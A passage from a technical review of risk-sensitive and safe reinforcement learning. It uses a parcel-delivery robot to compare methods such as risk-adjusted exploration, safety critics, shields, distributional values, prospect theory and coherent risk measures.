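Law's method needs a model of the environment that gives the probability and average reward of each outcome. The designer can supply this model, or the agent can estimate it from experience. The agent uses it to calculate

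Risk(s, a) = λH(s, a) − (1 − λ) E[r | s, a] / maxₐ′ |E[r | s, a′]|

H is the entropy of the next state, which measures how hard it is to predict where the action will lead. An action with only one possible outcome has an entropy of zero. The other term is the action's expected immediate reward, scaled so that the largest magnitude in that state is 1. The weight λ balances the two terms and is not a Lagrange multiplier.

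The agent then combines risk with the ordinary action value:

U(s, a) = p(1 − Risk(s, a)) + (1 − p)Q(s, a)

The agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(U/τ). The lower the "temperature" τ, the more often it picks the action with the highest U. This is standard Boltzmann exploration with U in place of Q. At p = 0 risk has no effect, and at p = 1 the agent ignores long-term value. For any p, the agent updates Q by the usual Sarsa or Q-learning rule.

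This definition does little to protect the parcel robot. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, as in most of Law's experiments, and the robot's returns divided by 10 to match Law's range, the short route has an entropy of 0.199 and the long route has an entropy of 0. But the short route's higher expected reward lowers its risk, so the two risks are almost equal, at −0.401 for the short route and −0.412 for the long one. The robot takes the short route on 95% of trips at p = 0, 74% at p = 0.6 and 45% at p = 1, so even at the most cautious setting it falls on about 2% of trips.

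Entropy also does not depend on whether a surprise is good or bad. The tip route from an earlier section has the same mean and entropy as the short route, so it has the same risk, even though its rare outcome is a large tip instead of a fall.

Another defect Law noticed is that raising p shrinks the influence of Q, so the agent chooses more randomly between equally risky actions. At p = 0.6, this has the same effect as raising the temperature from 0.05 to 0.125. A cautious agent therefore picks bad actions more often than it should.

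### Results in the cliff worlds

Law tested the method on two grids of 20 by 20 cells, one with the cliff close to the agent's path and one with it far away. A move went as intended with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped to a neighbouring cell. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling off the cliff, and 0 for all other moves. The risk measure covered the next two steps. Law averaged the results over 20 runs of 100 episodes each.

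When Law supplied a correct model, agents with intermediate values of p did best, with an advantage from the first episodes. At p = 1, the agent wandered for tens of thousands of steps per episode, and about 70% of episodes ended in a fall. This is probably because most cells are more than two steps from both the cliff and the goal. All moves from such a cell look about equally risky, so the agent moves at random until it reaches the goal or slips over the edge.

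Yet Law found in separate tests that the p = 1 agent had learned a fairly good policy by the end. Law suggests that the agent's long wandering gave it more data. The agent collected the data it needed despite its caution, which did not prevent the falls.

The method did less well when the agent had to learn the model, taking about twice as many episodes to reach the same score during training. On the grid with the nearby cliff, the risk-adjusted agent could end up with a worse policy than an agent using ordinary Boltzmann exploration when both used Sarsa, but it stayed ahead with Q-learning. On the grid with the distant cliff, the risk-adjusted agent was ahead whether or not it had to learn the model. A learned model is least accurate at the start, when the agent knows least about where the dangers are.

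### Avoiding surprises

Doina Precup, who had supervised Law's thesis, returned to the idea with Clement Gehring in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors* (Gehring and Precup, 2013). Their method needs no model. It measures how "controllable" an action is by the average size of its temporal-difference errors:

C(s, a) = −E|δ|

The agent estimates C alongside Q, using the error δ that it already calculates at each step, and picks the action with the highest

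Q(s, a) + ωC(s, a)

where ω is the weight on controllability. In their experiments it also picked a random action now and then.

Once the parcel robot's value for the short route has settled at 8.5, the average size of its errors there is 2.85. Under Gehring and Precup's method, the robot switches to the long route when ω exceeds about 0.53, but the stored value stays at 8.5. Neuneier and Mihatsch's reweighting of errors also subtracts a multiple of the average error size, but it does so in the stored value itself, which becomes 5.91 at κ = 0.5.

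Like Law's entropy, this measure doesn't distinguish the tip route from the short route. It also penalises actions the agent knows little about, because errors are large when value estimates are poor as well as when outcomes are random. The agent therefore explores familiar, predictable actions first. Many exploration methods instead give a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain.

Gehring and Precup first tested the method on an 18 by 18 grid with slippery patches. An ordinary move gave a reward of −1, and a move out of a slippery cell gave a random reward between −12 and 10. Agents that took controllability into account learned faster, and their results varied less between runs. But the average reward for leaving a slippery cell is also −1, so avoiding the patches lowers the expected return only through the occasional detour. The experiment shows that avoiding noise can help an agent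 learn, but it hardly tests what happens when the safer choice has a lower task value.

The second main test was a simulated helicopter that had to hover in random winds. Its state had 12 dimensions, and the agent chose among 256 combinations of control settings. A single bad action could cause a crash, while staying in the air required many good ones. Over 50 runs, agents with either of two positive values of ω flew significantly longer than one with ω = 0, even though Gehring and Precup had tuned the other settings for ω = 0. With ω = 50, the agent improved dramatically early on but became too cautious, explored too little and ended with a suboptimal policy. Gehring and Precup suggest lowering ω over time.

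### Which policy the values describe

Gehring and Precup say that controllability affects only the choice of actions, so the optimal values are "not polluted". However, they trained the helicopter with Sarsa, whose values depend on the policy the agent follows.

If the parcel robot takes the short route on only 20% of trips because of the risk, for example, Sarsa's estimate of the value of walking to the fork approaches 0.2 × 8.5 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.3, while Q-learning's estimate still approaches 8.5.

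Law claims that for any p below 1 the agent can still achieve optimality in the limit, unlike agents whose action values have been changed. For Q-learning, the claim is correct about the table of action values. Boltzmann exploration gives every action some chance, even at p = 1, so in theory the agent tries them all infinitely often. But as long as p stays above 0, the agent's choices can remain cautious, and with Sarsa the learned action values reflect those cautious choices.

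Gehring and Precup acknowledge that controllability would have to lose its influence over time for the agent to become optimal in the limit. They add that the known way to guarantee this is not useful in practice.

A designer can keep both kinds of value in separate tables. One, updated by Q-learning, estimates how much reward the robot could earn without caution. The other, updated by Sarsa, estimates how much it will earn with its present caution, and is the better basis for deciding whether to walk to the fork at all. The difference between them is how much reward the robot can expect to lose by being cautious. Both tables can learn from the same experience, but both need data on the short route if the robot still takes it sometimes.

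### Data that a cautious agent doesn't collect

Convergence in the limit can take a very long time. At a temperature of 0.05, an action whose adjusted utility is 0.5 below the best action's is 22,000 times less likely to be picked. If the gap is 1, the factor is 485 million. In one of Law's experiments, on a grid with a slippery region, agents avoided some cells entirely during training, so the values in their tables did not distinguish between the actions in those cells.

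Even a rough estimate of a risky action's value requires a fair amount of data. The short route's returns have a variance of 42.75, so the average over n trips has a standard error of √(42.75/n). To estimate the mean to within 1 with roughly 95% confidence, the robot needs about 171 short trips. If it takes the short route on 1% of trips, it will need about 17,000 trips in total. About nine of the 171 short trips will end in a fall, and exploring less often delays these falls without reducing their number.

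Law acknowledges that an agent that visits only safer states may get an inaccurate picture of its environment and learn a suboptimal policy, but considers this a reasonable trade-off for survival. Law also describes a world in which a cliff separates the agent from its food, and a risk-averse agent would stay on its side and starve.

**Off-policy evaluation** estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy collected. The usual method, importance sampling, weights each recorded episode by its probability under the policy of interest divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's unknown probabilities cancel, so the weight depends only on the two policies' action probabilities.

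Suppose a delivery passes five forks, and the robot takes the short branch at each with probability 0.1. If the designer uses importance sampling over whole deliveries to estimate the return from always taking the short branch, only one delivery in 100,000 is usable, and it gets a weight of 100,000. Q-learning can use more of the data because it learns from single steps. It can combine a Monday delivery that took the short branch at the first fork with a Tuesday delivery that took it at the second, provided the state records everything that affects what happens next.

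Neither method works if the robot never takes the short branch at one of the forks. Computing the weight would require dividing by zero, and Q-learning would have no data for updating that action's value. Both methods require coverage, which means that the recorded policy must sometimes take every action that the policy of interest would take. A neural network will still output a value for an action without data, but only by extrapolating from other actions.

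The robot can collect this data in a simulator without real falls, but the values it learns are then correct for the simulator. If the short route has a 3% chance of a fall in the simulator instead of the real 5%, its learned value is 9.1 instead of 8.5. To correct this error, the designer still needs the missing data on how often the real robot falls.

Demonstrations are another source of data. A human courier who walks the short route shows that it leads to the customer and roughly how long it takes. But if the courier falls on 1% of trips, the recorded returns will average 9.7, which won't match the robot's average because people and robots slip at different rates. A designer can avoid this difference by steering the robot remotely. But if the operator is careful and always chooses the long route, the data will still contain no trips on the short route, just as it would if a careful robot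 had collected it.

### Safety critics

In agents with neural networks, an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates values. Many recent methods add a safety critic, which estimates future harm or the chance of avoiding it. Geibel and Wysotzki's table of risks was an early version of this idea.

*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) uses two actors and two critics. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent doesn't know at first which task it faces, so both critics' estimates depend on what it has inferred about the task as well as its physical state.

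The task actor and task critic deal with reward. The safety actor tries only to stay safe, and the safety critic estimates the probability of staying safe after an action if the safety actor takes over. Ignoring discounting, this probability obeys

Q_safe(s, a) = g(s) E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

where g(s) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the safety actor's next action. If the probability for the task actor's proposed action falls below a threshold, the safety actor chooses the action instead.

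The two critics' predictions assume different future actions. For the parcel robot's walk to the fork, the safety critic should give a 100% probability of staying safe, because the safety actor would then take the long route. This holds even if the task actor would take the short route, which is safe only 95% of the time. With a threshold of 98%, the safety actor would let the robot walk to the fork and override the task actor's choice of the short route there.

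The task critic evaluates the task actor, which is not the best policy for the task reward alone because training also penalises it for unsafe choices. The critic's update does not account for the safety actor's overrides. If the task actor still proposes the short route at the fork, the critic's value for walking to the fork is based on that route, although the robot will take the long one. This gap should shrink as the task actor learns to propose safe actions. The update also includes a bonus for random behaviour, a common way to encourage exploration, so the critic's estimates are not purely expected sums of task rewards.

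Li and colleagues use a discounted version of the safety probability because its update is guaranteed to converge. It equals the probability that no accident occurs before a random stopping time. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that is certain to cause an accident after 100 steps still has a safety value of 0.63. If the accident comes after 1,000 steps, the value is 0.99996, which would pass almost any threshold. The discounted value approaches the true probability as the discount factor approaches 1.

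In one test of the method, a simulated running robot had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5. The agent trained on 100 target speeds and then faced 30 new ones. It almost never broke the limit, while an agent that used a Lagrange multiplier on expected cost broke it more often. For targets below the limit, it performed about as well as an agent with no safety mechanism. For a target of 3, any safe agent must miss by at least 1.5 at every step, so some loss of reward was unavoidable. The evidence comes from two benchmarks with the same simulated robot and only three training runs each.

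### Shields and backup policies

Li and colleagues' safety actor is a shield, a mechanism that replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. A shield can protect the agent during training, when its policy is still unreliable. The shield's effect on the action values depends on how the designer records a replaced action.

Suppose the robot proposes the short route and the shield makes it take the long one.

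| What the designer records | Value stored for the short route |
|---|---|
| The short route ended the episode with a penalty of 1 | −1 |
| The short route brought the return of 7 | 7 |
| The long route brought the return of 7 | No new data |

None of these records gives the short route its task value of 8.5. The return of 7 is correct for proposing the short route while the shield is active, but an agent that relied on it after the designer removed the shield would have no warning about falls. Li and colleagues record the action the robot carried out, so their data are accurate but contain nothing about the action the shield replaced.

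Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, penalize actions that trigger a safety intervention. Their method, SAILR, compares the risk of each proposed action with the risk of letting a backup policy act instead. If the proposed action is riskier by more than a set margin, the backup policy takes over. The learning algorithm then treats the episode as if the action had ended it with a reward of −1.

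Comparing the two risks matters when the agent is already in danger. If the robot is sliding and the backup policy itself has a 60% chance of falling, a rule that forbids any action with a risk above 5% would forbid everything. SAILR would still allow any action no riskier than the backup policy. As a result, SAILR always allows at least one action, and the best policy for the altered reward never triggers the shield, so the designer can remove the shield after training. If the risk estimates are exact and the margin is zero, the final policy's risk exceeds the backup policy's by at most ε, the amount by which training fell short of the best policy for the altered reward.

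Wagener and colleagues also proved a limit on how much task reward the method can lose. If π∗ is any policy the designer would like to match and π̂ is the learned one, then

V(π∗) − V(π̂) ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

where P is the discounted probability that π∗ would trigger the shield. They assume that each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is 1/(1 − γ). If P is 1%, the shield can therefore cost at most 2% of the highest possible return. If P is 50% or more, the bound guarantees nothing. They attribute this loss to the shield's restriction of where the agent can explore, and say that any method based on intervention will have it.

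SAILR therefore protects the agent during training, but it deliberately changes the values that Law advises leaving untouched, so that the agent learns to avoid actions the shield would replace. A designer who also wants task values could train a second critic on the original rewards, but neither critic would have data on what those actions lead to.

### Several values at once

Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single reward with a list of rewards, such as one for task progress and one for falls. The agent learns a separate value for each reward, using the usual update. For a fixed policy, the value of a weighted sum of rewards equals the same weighted sum of the separate values, so the designer can change the weights without collecting new data or repeating the evaluation.

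However, the best policy may change with the weights. Suppose a fall carries a penalty of 40, so the robot plans to take the long route. For the action of walking to the fork, it stores a task value of 7 and 0 expected falls. The designer then lowers the penalty to 10. The short route is now worth 8.5 − 0.05 × 10 = 8, but the robot still values the walk at 7 because its stored numbers are for the old policy. If another job offers a guaranteed 7.5, the robot will take that job and get 0.5 less than it would by taking the short route.

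One solution is to store a set of pairs of task value and risk for each action, with one pair for every policy that is best under some weights. For the walk to the fork, the set contains (7, 0) and (8.5, 0.05). With a penalty of 10, these pairs score 7 and 8, so the robot walks to the fork and takes the short route. The designer can also use the set to work out the return and risk of any mixture of the two routes. The set keeps the task value of both cautious and risk-neutral behaviour, but it can grow quickly when there are many decisions or many kinds of harm. The agent still needs experience of the short route to learn the second pair.

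Listing the rewards separately helps only with harms that the designer has already defined. A successor representation can also help with harms defined later, because it stores the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit each state. If the designer later decides that crossing a certain lawn is harmful, the agent can calculate the expected harm of its current policy by multiplying its expected visits to the lawn by the new penalty. To find the best route around the lawn, it would have to learn again or store expected visits for several policies.

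### The whole distribution of returns

Distributional reinforcement learning stores the probability of each possible return instead of only the mean. If Z(s, a) is the random return after an action, it obeys a version of the Bellman equation:

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γZ(s′, a′)

The designer can use the short route's distribution to calculate its mean, variance, worst case and CVaR at any level, and can switch between these criteria at the fork without retraining the robot.

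But the distribution still depends on what the agent will do later. If the robot always takes the long route, the distribution for walking to the fork is 7 with probability 1, and it includes none of the short route's outcomes. Storing distributions also doesn't stop plans from reversing, as they did in the earlier coin example, if the agent chooses by CVaR in each state.

In practice, agents store an approximation of the return distribution. One common method stores a fixed number of quantiles, which are the returns at evenly spaced points in the distribution. With five quantiles, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, all five stored numbers for the short route would be 10. Their average would be 10 instead of 8.5 because none of them would represent a fall. With 200 quantiles, ten would be −20 and the average would be correct. A method meant to preserve more information can thus get the task value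 wrong if its approximation is too coarse to include rare disasters.

The distribution of task returns also omits any harm that the task reward doesn't include. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead learn a distribution of future harm and keep an ordinary critic for the task reward. The agent may take only actions that keep the CVaR of future harm below a limit.

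The safety mechanism converts the actor's output into a safe movement, and this conversion changes as the agent learns more about the danger. If the task critic stored a value for each output, the same output would lead to different movements at different points in training. Günster and colleagues therefore have the critic store values for the movements themselves. Each value then always refers to the same movement, although it is still calculated on the assumption that the agent will act safely afterwards.

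Their main version assumes that future harm follows a normal distribution, which can be a poor assumption for rare accidents. If a trip has a 5% chance of one fall, the worst 1% of trips all end in a fall, so the true CVaR is 1. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 0.63. They also tested a version that uses quantiles.

As an agent becomes safer, it begins to forget which situations are dangerous, because it learns from a limited store of recent experience in which safe steps gradually replace earlier unsafe ones. Günster and colleagues keep a second, smaller store of unsafe steps and include some of them in every round of training. This preserves old data on harm but adds none about places the agent has stopped visiting.

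Günster and colleagues compared the method with other safe learning methods on three simulated tasks. It did clearly better on both safety and task performance when a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without hitting another robot's moving arm. In air hockey, it was safer during training but learned more slowly, and its final policy hit the puck more cautiously near the edges of the table. The agent gradually expanded the small region it initially treated as safe, but its predictions of harm remained poor in the corners. Günster and colleagues acknowledge that training directly on real robots remains difficult, because a robot has to enter unsafe states before it can learn to predict harm.

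## Choosing an objective that matches human attitudes to risk

An agent that stores task values, risks or whole distributions of returns still needs a rule for choosing between actions. García and Fernández write that it "seems difficult" to find an objective that correctly models our intuition of risk awareness, and they criticise worst-case and variance-based criteria as pessimistic. Risk neutrality does not match intuition either. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. They add that a car whose only goal was never to crash would never leave the garage.

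This difficulty is separate from the loss of task values. Keeping the parcel robot's task values of 8.5 and 7 in a second table does not determine whether the extra 1.5 is worth a 5% chance of a fall.

### Whose intuition

A designer who wants to match human attitudes to risk could aim for the choices people actually make, the choices they would make after careful thought, or the risks that would be acceptable to those who might get hurt. These can differ. For example, a courier in a hurry may take the short route every day, but might decide that the long route is better after seeing how many falls the short one causes in a year. Pedestrians on the short route might object to it whatever the courier thinks.

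Experiments on decision-making mostly show what people choose. To learn what they would choose on reflection, a designer also has to decide which of their choices are mistakes. The designer also has to ask pedestrians to find out what they would accept.

### Expected utility and the evidence against it

Law introduces expected utility, the usual starting point, with a bet that Bernoulli described in 1738. A player tosses a coin until it comes up heads, and receives 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on the nth toss. Each possible n adds 1 dollar to the expected payoff, so the expected payoff is infinite, yet few people would pay a large sum to play. The bet is worth only 4 dollars to a player who maximises the expected logarithm of the payoff.

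A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and a person picks the option with the highest expected (average) utility. For the parcel robot, we can set u(−20) = 0 and u(10) = 1, which gives the short route an expected utility of 0.95. Someone whose utility for a return of 7 is above 0.95 prefers the long route. A risk-neutral person's utility for 7 is 0.9, so they prefer the short route. Expected utility theory allows either attitude but requires a person to apply the same utility function to every choice.

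In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a pattern of choices that no utility function can reproduce. In a version that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used in 1979, people choose between a certain 2,400 and a gamble that pays 2,500 with probability 33%, 2,400 with probability 66% and nothing with probability 1%. Most take the certain 2,400. People also choose between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, and here most prefer the chance of 2,500. With u(0) = 0, the preference for the certain amount means that

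u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides gives 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500), which contradicts the other preference. Together, the two preferences violate the independence axiom, as did the cap on the chance of a fall in an earlier section.

Law's thesis uses the name "Allais paradox" for a different experiment. Most people prefer a certain gain of 500 to an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing, but prefer an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing to a certain loss of 500. This reversal, called the reflection effect, is by itself compatible with expected utility, because a utility function that is concave for gains and convex for losses produces both choices.

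The conflict appears in Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment, where people received either 1,000 before choosing between the gains or 2,000 before choosing between the losses. In both cases, the options were a certain total of 1,500 or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. People still chose differently in the two cases, so they could not have been maximising the expected utility of the final total.

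Expected utility also links attitudes to small and large stakes too closely. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) raises this objection to exponential utility, citing a theorem by Matthew Rabin. If someone with exponential utility is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of losing 100 or winning 110, their risk aversion is θ ≈ 0.0009. They would then refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 or winning any amount, however large. Few people who turn down the small bet would be that cautious about the large one.

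### Prospect theory and the parcel robot

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, measures outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In the cumulative version that they published in 1992, the value of a gain or loss x, with their median parameters, is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponents are below 1, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss count more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. The theory also replaces a probability p with a weight

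w(p) = pᶜ / ( pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ )^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. When an option has several possible gains, the weight of each depends on its rank among them, and the same is true of losses.

These weights explain the Allais pattern. Raising the probability of a gain from 99% to 100% increases its weight by 0.088, while raising it from 33% to 34% adds 0.005. People will therefore give up more to remove the last 1% of doubt than to make an unlikely gain slightly more likely.

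If the reference point is a return of 0, a safe trip on the short route is a gain of 10 and a fall is a loss of 20. The value of the short route is then

0.793 × 7.59 − 0.111 × 31.4 = 2.5

The long route is a certain gain of 7, with a value of 7^0.88 = 5.5, so the robot takes it. But if the robot's trips usually bring 10, its reference point might be 10 instead. A safe trip on the short route is then neither a gain nor a loss, a fall is a loss of 30, and the long route is a certain loss of 3. The short route now has the higher value, −5.0 compared with −5.9 for the long route.

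| Route | Mean return | Value with reference point 0 | Value with reference point 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.5 | 2.5 | −5.0 |
| Long | 7 | 5.5 | −5.9 |
| Past the customer who sometimes tips | 8.5 | 8.0 | −2.6 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | −17.1 |

If only the short and long routes are available, the robot switches between them at a reference point of about 8.9, although the chance of a fall, the possible returns and the parameters are the same on either side of that point. The robot's state would have to include whatever determines the reference point, such as its recent earnings, just as it would have to include the running total for CVaR.

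This also makes it hard for a designer to find an acceptable risk by asking people. Someone with these median parameters and a reference point of 0 would accept the short route only if the chance of a fall were below about 1.1%. With a reference point of 10, the same person would accept a chance of up to 6.6%. A question that describes the long route as "a gain of 7" could therefore lead to a much stricter limit than one that describes it as "3 less than usual".

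### When a changing attitude makes sense

Animals' attitudes to risk can reverse too. Law describes an experiment in which small birds called yellow-eyed juncos could feed at a station that always provided three seeds or at one that provided none or six with equal probability. At 19°C, three seeds were enough to maintain a bird's energy, and the birds preferred the constant supply. At 1°C, three seeds were not enough, and the birds preferred the gamble.

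Law takes this as evidence that a measure of risk can be more useful than expected utility, but expected utility can explain the birds' behaviour if the outcome that matters is survival. Both stations provide three seeds on average. Suppose a bird needs at least four to get through a cold night. The constant station gives it no chance of surviving, while the other gives it a 50% chance, so a bird that maximises its probability of survival should gamble in the cold.

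The parcel robot might face a similar threshold. If it needs a return of at least 8 to pay for its next charge, the short route meets that threshold 95% of the time and the long route never does. A robot might instead take the short route only because it earned 10 yesterday. The choice is the same, but a designer who understood the difference might want to preserve only the first reason.

### A learner fitted to human choices

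Prospect theory assumes that people know the probabilities of outcomes. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn them, as people often do. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, by Shen and colleagues, presents a method that does not need known probabilities. It passes temporal-difference errors through a utility function, so the reference point is the learner's current estimate. An outcome counts as a gain if it is better than expected and as a loss if it is worse.

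They fitted this model to the choices of 30 healthy young adults who played stockbrokers. Each player completed 80 rounds of three decisions. At each decision, the player invested between 0 and 3 euros, and the amount affected both the immediate reward and the next market state. The path with the highest investments returned 90 per round on average, while the path with the lowest lost 9.75. In the last 60 rounds, 17 players mostly followed the high-investment path, 6 mostly followed the low-investment path, and 7 had no clear preference.

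Shen and colleagues compared their model with ordinary Q-learning and with a version that applied a utility function to the rewards. They scored each model on how well it fit the data, with a penalty for extra parameters; lower scores are better. Their model scored 500 points below ordinary Q-learning, while the version with utilities for rewards scored only 23 points below it. For most players, the fitted function was risk-averse for positive errors and risk-seeking for negative ones, much as prospect theory describes for gains and losses. Activity in brain scans also correlated with their model's fitted action values, but not with those from ordinary Q-learning.

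The fit is good evidence that the model describes how these players learned, but weaker evidence that they wanted to avoid risk. The reported standard deviations of the returns were 14.9 for the high-investment path and 6.9 for the low-investment one. These are small compared with the difference of almost 100 between the means, so even a fairly cautious player who knew the probabilities should have invested more. Players who invested little also seldom reached the states along the better path, so they may have lacked the data to discover it.

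A learner of this kind can also be less cautious than a risk-neutral one. One of the paper's illustrative functions has the same general shape as most of the fitted ones. It values a positive error at √δ and a negative error at −1.5√|δ|. For the short route, the estimate q settles where

0.95√(10 − q) = 0.05 × 1.5√(q + 20)

which gives q = 9.8, well above the true mean of 8.5. The square root shrinks the large, rare error from a fall so much that the fall has an effective weight of only 0.6%, compared with its true probability of 5%. In the earlier calculation with prospect theory, it had a weight of 11%. Two models that both describe human attitudes therefore differ on whether the robot should worry more or less than a risk-neutral agent about a rare fall.

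### Inferring attitudes from behaviour

A designer may prefer to learn a particular person's attitude to risk from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective that would explain that behaviour. Most such methods assume that people are risk-neutral, so they attribute a driver's caution to different goals and may predict that driver's behaviour badly in a dangerous situation.

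Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, model the person as risk-sensitive. Their algorithm adjusts the parameters of a model based on behavioural economics until the model's choices resemble the person's. They demonstrated it on a grid world and on a model of how ride-sharing passengers respond to price changes, which they built from a company's data on prices and travel times. Singh and colleagues object that the designer must choose the type of risk measure and the form of the utility function in advance. The algorithm also has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem each time it updates its parameters, which is slow in large environments.

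Singh and colleagues instead assume that a person considers a range of possible probabilities and judges each action by its highest expected cost within that range. Suppose a courier thinks the chance of a fall on the short route could be anything up to h. The courier then values that route at 10 − 30h. If the courier takes the long route when it returns 7, h is at least 10%. If the courier switches to the short route when the long one returns only 4, h is at most 20%. Each further choice can narrow the range, and for single decisions the method finds the range by linear programming.

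In a test of a version for sequences of decisions, ten people drove in a commercial simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. From about one minute of training data per person, the method inferred driving styles that ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. It predicted participants' behaviour more accurately than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. However, nobody could get hurt in the simulator, so participants may have taken risks they would avoid on a real road.

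The inferred attitude to risk also depends on the cost function the designer assumes. A risk-neutral person who assigned a fall a return of −50 instead of −20 could make the same two choices as the courier. Observing more choices between the short and long routes may not help, because doubling the weight of a rare fall has much the same effect as lowering its return. The route with occasional tips is more informative. A courier who averages the worst half of outcomes values it at 7 and would take a guaranteed 8 instead, while a risk-neutral courier values it at 8.5 and would refuse. Singh and colleagues also treat the case where the cost function and the attitude to risk are both unknown, but the data must still include choices that separate the two.

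The preference data used to train language models have a similar gap, because labellers compare finished answers, not gambles between answers. Suppose the reward model gives three answers rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the language model is trained to maximise expected reward, the middle answer counts as exactly as good as an even chance of the best or the worst. The labels don't show whether people would agree, because the differences in reward come from how consistently labellers preferred one answer to another. If the worst answer could cause serious harm, labellers might much prefer to be sure of getting the middle one.

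### Axioms for a sensible measure of risk

Another approach is to list the properties that any reasonable measure of risk should have, without asking what people do. In finance, Artzner and colleagues proposed four such axioms in 1999, and researchers call a measure that satisfies them coherent. Majumdar and Pavone adapted these axioms to robots and added two more. They imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and the size of the deposit measures the risk.

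- **Monotonicity:** if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain cost of c raises the deposit by c.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every cost by the same factor multiplies the deposit by that factor.
- **Subadditivity:** the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.
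- **Comonotone additivity:** if two robots' costs always rise and fall together, their joint deposit equals the sum of the separate ones.
- **Law invariance:** two robots with the same probability of each cost need the same deposit.

Expected cost, worst-case cost and CVaR satisfy all six axioms, so the designer still has to decide how cautious the robot should be. But the axioms exclude some common measures, including value at risk. Suppose two robots each have an independent 5% chance of a fall that costs 30. If the agency sets deposits by value at risk at the 6% level, each robot alone needs no deposit, because its chance of a fall is below 6%. Together they have a 9.75% chance of at least one fall and need a deposit of 30, which violates subadditivity. With CVaR at the same level, the deposits are 25 for each robot alone and 31.25 for both together.

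Artzner and colleagues also proved that a measure is coherent exactly when it equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. This is why Singh and colleagues can describe a person's attitude to risk as a range of probabilities. It also helps explain an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people choose to draw from the first urn whether the $10 prize is for a red ball or a black one. No single estimate of the second urn's contents justifies both choices. But someone who thinks it contains between 40 and 60 red balls, and judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, values the second urn at $4 and the first at $5 whichever colour wins.

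### Which human choices break the axioms

The Allais pattern violates expected utility but not these axioms. A measure that gives 90% weight to the average and 10% to the worst case satisfies all six. Under this measure, the first gamble in the Allais experiment scores 0.9 × 2,409 = 2,168, which is less than the certain 2,400. In the second choice, the worst outcome is nothing either way, so the 33% chance of 2,500 scores higher because its average is higher. A designer can therefore account for people's concern with certainty and still have a coherent measure.

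The reflection effect violates the axioms. Suppose one robot loses 1,000 if a coin lands heads and another loses 1,000 if the same coin lands tails. Together they always lose 1,000, so their joint deposit is 1,000. Law invariance makes their separate deposits equal, and subadditivity then requires each to be at least 500. Someone who prefers an even chance of losing 1,000 to a certain loss of 500 treats the gamble as if its deposit were less than 500.

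A similar argument rules out overvaluing rare gains. With the median parameters and a reference point of 0, the route with occasional tips is valued the same as a certain return of 10.6, although it averages only 8.5. A robot with these values would choose this route over a guaranteed 10, and the company would earn about 150 less over a hundred trips.

Moving the reference point conflicts with translation invariance. With a reference point of 0, the short route is as good as a certain return of 2.9. Subtracting 10 from every outcome should lower this to −7.1, but prospect theory gives −2.5. The subtraction turns the usual result of a safe trip from a gain into no change, and changes how much a fall matters relative to the other outcomes.

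Positive homogeneity is harder to judge. It avoids the implausible link between small and large bets that exponential utility creates. An agent that maximises CVaR at the 95% level (the average over the worst 95% of outcomes) would refuse an even chance of losing 100 or winning 110, but it would accept an even chance of losing 1,000 or winning 1,200. Majumdar and Pavone defend the axiom by comparing it to a change of currency. However, multiplying real losses by 100 is different from counting them in cents. A company with 1,000 in the bank can survive a loss of 20 but not one of 2,000, and it may reasonably want more than 100 times the protection. The designer could include the cost of bankruptcy in the larger loss, but that loss would then be more than 100 times the smaller one.

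### Whether a machine should share human attitudes

Copying human attitudes to risk is most justified when a machine has to predict people. A self-driving car needs to predict whether the driver ahead will brake or try to get through a gap. If that driver takes more risks after losing time in traffic, a model without this tendency will make worse predictions. This doesn't mean the car should drive the same way.

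Respect for people's preferences is another reason to match their attitudes to risk. A passenger who dislikes risk may be willing to arrive later, and a designer has no obvious right to overrule that choice just because it lowers the expected return. This reason is weaker when the preference depends on how the question is worded. If a passenger accepts a 1.1% risk under one description and a 6.6% risk under another, copying either answer lets whoever wrote the question control the result.

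A designer could show the passenger both descriptions and ask again. If the passenger then settles on 3%, that is a better estimate of their considered preference than either original answer. But some inconsistencies may remain even after people understand them. Someone may still choose the certain 2,400 in the Allais experiment because they would bitterly regret giving up a sure gain. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether regret should count as an outcome.

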